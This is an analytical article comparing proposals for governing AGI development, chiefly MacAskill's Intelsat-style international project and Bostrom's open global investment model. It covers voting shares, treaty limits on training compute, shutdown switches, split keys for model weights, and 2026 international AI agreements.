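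*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) gives a discouraging precedent. During the war, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after it ended. Once the bomb worked, Congress cut off the allies with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. Bostrom suggests physical safeguards, such as placing data centres in several countries or giving governments cryptographic keys so that a large enough group could shut the computers down. Allies would have to secure these before the lead grew.

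### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom would rather rely on companies than on a new treaty organisation. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and investors around the world can buy shares. He calls this "basically the status quo", though he would add stronger protection against seizure and better corporate governance. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and he offers the model for comparison without strongly committing to it.

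Bostrom prefers this to an Intelsat for AGI partly because companies and property law already exist, while a treaty takes time. AI companies would be more likely to accept it, and governments would not have to fund it. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover.

He argues that American property rights are legally harder to override than treaties. Congress can cancel a treaty's effect in American law with a later statute, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. However, compensation would not restore their influence over AGI, and money can be an inadequate substitute. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the Sioux have refused the $100 million that the Supreme Court awarded them for the Black Hills, which the US seized in the 1870s, because they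 want the land.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. The second figure is 1 minus the American share of the world's population, 4.2%. By the same calculation, a coalition with 15% of the world's people would score 0.85 if they all had equal stakes. Equal stakes are an optimistic assumption in both cases, but by this measure an Intelsat for AGI could be fairer than open investment.

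Bostrom accepts that an AGI project modeled on Intelsat might seem more legitimate and might spare other countries from paying American tax on their profits. China might also be more willing to close its own projects in favor of a joint one than in favor of an American company.

On LessWrong, Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily. Another reader doubted that investors in China could rely on property rights. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would be just as desirable, though less likely for that reason.

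Others worried that executives could bias a powerful AI in their own favour, or that a company could use it to seize power. Bostrom replied that officials misuse their positions too, and that both the company and the host government could stop a dangerous project, while a government project has only one check. This is less reassuring for other countries, because both checks would be in the US in the American version. Foreign investors might also have little say. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares have one vote each and founders' shares can have 1,000. Founders with 0.1% of the shares could then outvote everyone else if the remaining shares had one vote each.

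## The draft plan for an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill wants governments rather than shareholders to control AGI because the first project to build it might end up ruling the world. In his plan, the US would run the project day to day, and its allies could block US decisions on only a few major questions. Their power to do so depends on how members count votes, which he leaves unclear, and on whether the US would still respect the treaty once the project had AGI.

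### Why MacAskill wants a coalition

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar describe how an AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide what an AGI should do when its rules are unclear, and who may change those rules. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every system the AGI built. After a large intelligence explosion, the board might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and it would be up to the board whether to give power back.

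MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative. It requires alignment to work and progress to be fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A coalition might be more likely to reach it than a single country, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer outsiders strong enough to resist. They still prefer a coalition, because the other governments could oppose a member that turned authoritarian.

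This also adds to the case against private companies and a UN project. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive, or at best its largest shareholders, and the government would probably take over in a hurry without involving allies. A UN project would require the US to give up far more power, so pressing for one might lead the US to go ahead alone.

MacAskill and Hadshar also think a UN project would add less than it seems. A coalition of 100 million people represents 100 million times as many people as a single ruler, but going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies the number by only about ten. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. These ratios are a crude measure of how many moral views a government takes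 into account, and they don't make it fair to exclude most of humanity. MacAskill accepts that his list of founders is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

### Members and money

In Forethought's January 2026 design, US allies would first form a bloc to strengthen their bargaining position, then make a deal with Washington. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus four that supply essential parts of the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later. It could still buy equity as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

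| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23 | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population. If 150 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would get about 0.08% of the project. Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI against these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

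The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts that because the project would gain a bigger lead and more room to pause. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would pay ten times that, so he thinks the project should ideally start soon.

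### The limit on outside training

Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) outside it. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

MacAskill explains this narrow target in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Automated AI research worries him most because it could set off an intelligence explosion. He would also restrict very large training runs aimed at chip design or catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep building other advanced systems, and governments would use prizes, subsidies and advance orders to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Outsiders would have less reason to race, and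 decision-makers would have better tools to handle rapid change.

Only a few companies could afford training runs above the limit, so the project could test their models during training or place supervisors inside the companies. MacAskill admits that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. A reader also asked how anyone could draw a bright line around AI research ability. MacAskill compares this to fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. But fraud involves trying to deceive someone, while a company that improves an ordinary programming assistant also improves a tool for AI research. Supervisors would have to decide how much improvement to allow.

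The largest current models may already be close to the limit or above it, though this is an extrapolation from GPT-4, not a measurement of any current model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and thought that training runs could be 10,000 times larger by 2030. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, this implies growth of about 3.7 times a year. The limit is 50 times GPT-4's figure, so at that rate the largest training runs would reach it in early 2026, about three years after GPT-4's release. By 2030, they would be 200 times the limit.

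The project could change the limit as algorithms improve. MacAskill's list of major decisions that need allied support includes neither changing the limit nor approving individual outside training runs. If members treated both as ordinary decisions, the US could exempt its own companies.

### Switches and keys

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres if, for example, the US tried to take full control of them after creating AGI.

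In the footnotes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the US might refuse this. Lukas Finnveden suggested a weaker version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies owned the half of the chips outside the US and destroyed them, the US would still have half the project's computing power. Destroying them might delay an American takeover but would not prevent it.

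The founders would also encrypt the model weights and divide access among themselves, if this proves technically feasible, so that two thirds of them must agree to unlock the model. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method for splitting a secret number such as an encryption key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. They can hide it in the line

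y = 7 + 3x

and give each member one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it meets the vertical axis at 7. One member alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere. To require six of nine founders, they would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

This protects a stored model better than one in use. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines might then copy them. The rule also counts countries rather than equity, so six allies could unlock the model without the US. American negotiators would probably object to that at least as strongly as to the switches.

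### Who could win a two-thirds vote

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the US has. Major decisions need two thirds. They include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

MacAskill doesn't work out who could reach two thirds, so the calculation here is not his. The answer depends on whether non-voting equity counts towards the total.

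| Who can vote | Does non-voting equity count? | US share of total (%) | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | No | 77.6 | 0 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | No | 67.5 | 0 |
| Founders and other countries that buy all 23 points | No | 57.8 | 8 |
| Founders only | Yes | 52.0 | 14.7 |

If non-voting equity doesn't count toward the two-thirds threshold, the US can pass major decisions alone as long as voting equity totals 78 points or less, because its 52 points are two thirds of 78. The founders start with 67 points. So if countries in good standing can't vote, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on sale before the US needed anyone else's votes. The US would therefore have a reason to prefer selling those points to companies, which get no votes.

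If non-voting equity does count and only the founders vote, they hold 67 points between them and need 66.7 to pass a major decision. Any founder with more than a third of a point could block one. The allies would average almost two points each, so only a very small shareholder, possibly New Zealand, would lack a veto. Depending on how the clause is read, it could therefore give the US complete control or require near-unanimity.

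In his main text, MacAskill adds that two thirds of the founders must also agree. The US would then need five allies, and any four founders could block it, however members counted the equity. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits this condition and, as written, might even let the US amend the treaty alone. The 1964 Intelsat rule, which required 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, would have avoided this problem. The draft treaty also omits the switches and the divided weights. These omissions may be oversights in a rough text, but they affect the allies' main protections.

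MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting shares because after AGI a country could rapidly increase its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and claim more votes. They reject one vote per country because people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Fixed shares would stop the US from gaining votes as it grew, but would also keep its share at 52% unless members agreed to change it.

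### What the US would gain

MacAskill's first argument for American participation is that allies would share the cost, though the saving would be moderate. Founders pay in proportion to their equity, while countries in good standing seem to receive their 10% free. If so, the US would own 52% of the equity but cover about 58% of the cost, because only 90% of the equity is paid for. Of a $1 trillion project, the US would pay $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and outside buyers $256 billion. Private investors could supply much of that outside money without a treaty.

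Access to researchers and chips may matter more. Foreign researchers might not want to help build an AGI that leaves the US wholly dominant, and American researchers might be more willing to work for a coalition and tolerate strict security, especially under an unpopular president. The US could also secure priority access to advanced chips, and perhaps a promise from manufacturers to sell the best ones only to the project. But that promise would depend heavily on TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, and Taiwan would not be a founder.

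If the US refused, allies could withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European joint venture that now sells more airliners than Boeing. The most extreme options MacAskill mentions are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

The milder economic threats could hurt both sides, and the allies have some different interests. Belfield notes that East Asian allies depend on the US for defence against China, which makes it hard for them to join a rival project. MacAskill replies that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI could soon leave them powerless. He also thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little. But a smaller concession also gives the allies less protection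 in return for their money and chips.

Belfield has a less demanding proposal, a partnership between the US, its allies and leading AI companies. The US government would make the decisions, and allies would have a right to be consulted but probably no votes. The computers would be in the US under American security. The proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive different levels of access. Members would begin with a pilot project and gradually bring the remaining private and national projects into it.

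Belfield judges this better than both private companies and a national project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Allies could restrain Washington by threatening to leave, and it would be harder to hide a training run or a surprise attack in a joint project. But an ally that quit after AGI arrived would leave behind the data centres and probably the models. The votes, switches and keys in MacAskill's plan are meant to deal with that problem, but they also make the plan harder for the US to accept.

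### Whether the treaty could still bind the US

The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar want to wait because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and AGI could help design one.

If its advantage grows, the US might no longer need its allies by the deadline, which is a weakness of the Intelsat model. If the economy doubled every year after AGI, it would be 32 times larger after five years. MacAskill also doesn't explain what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the temporary terms continued, the US would keep its 52%.

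MacAskill considers the same problem in Forethought's note proposing a one-month pause and an international convention. One objection is that agreements would have no force once the US held all the power. He answers that American leaders might keep their word anyway, or that the agreements could include enforcement measures, such as requiring AI development to continue through an international collaboration. Intelsat for AGI would already be such a collaboration, so it could bind an unwilling US only if the switches, keys and founders' veto worked. The treaty would have to include all three before AGI existed.

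MacAskill has since become more doubtful about the whole idea. In a footnote to the forum version, MacAskill gives two reasons:

- He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven only by better software, without more chips, would be fairly mild.
- He also thinks it more likely that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

The first project is less likely to become a world government if the intelligence explosion is mild, and there is less need for a monopoly that can pause development if companies solve alignment. He still tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option. The treaty would also be easier to enforce in a mild explosion, because the US would still need its allies, even though the plan would matter less in that case.

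### Signs of support in 2026

Governments made several agreements about AI in 2026, but none provided for shared control of an AGI project. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and was open to others. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine. Four of them, Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, are among MacAskill's proposed founders.

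*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models and faster warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers that signed also promised ways to shut down their own models, including during training. The companies would control these shutdown mechanisms, whereas MacAskill would give that control to governments.

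The US has been more active on chips. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The Netherlands stayed out at first, as Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported. By June, the members listed in Combs (2026), *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, included seven of the nine proposed founders, all except Canada and New Zealand. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU that month, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

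In November, the US, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that it set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

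Pax Silica shows that Washington can bring most of the proposed founders together quickly. But according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration under the initiative in June that favoured growth over strict AI regulation. A treaty limit on large training runs would be a sharp change of direction. The US has also obtained promises of cooperation on chips without giving its allies any votes over AGI, which weakens one of MacAskill's main reasons for the US to offer those votes.
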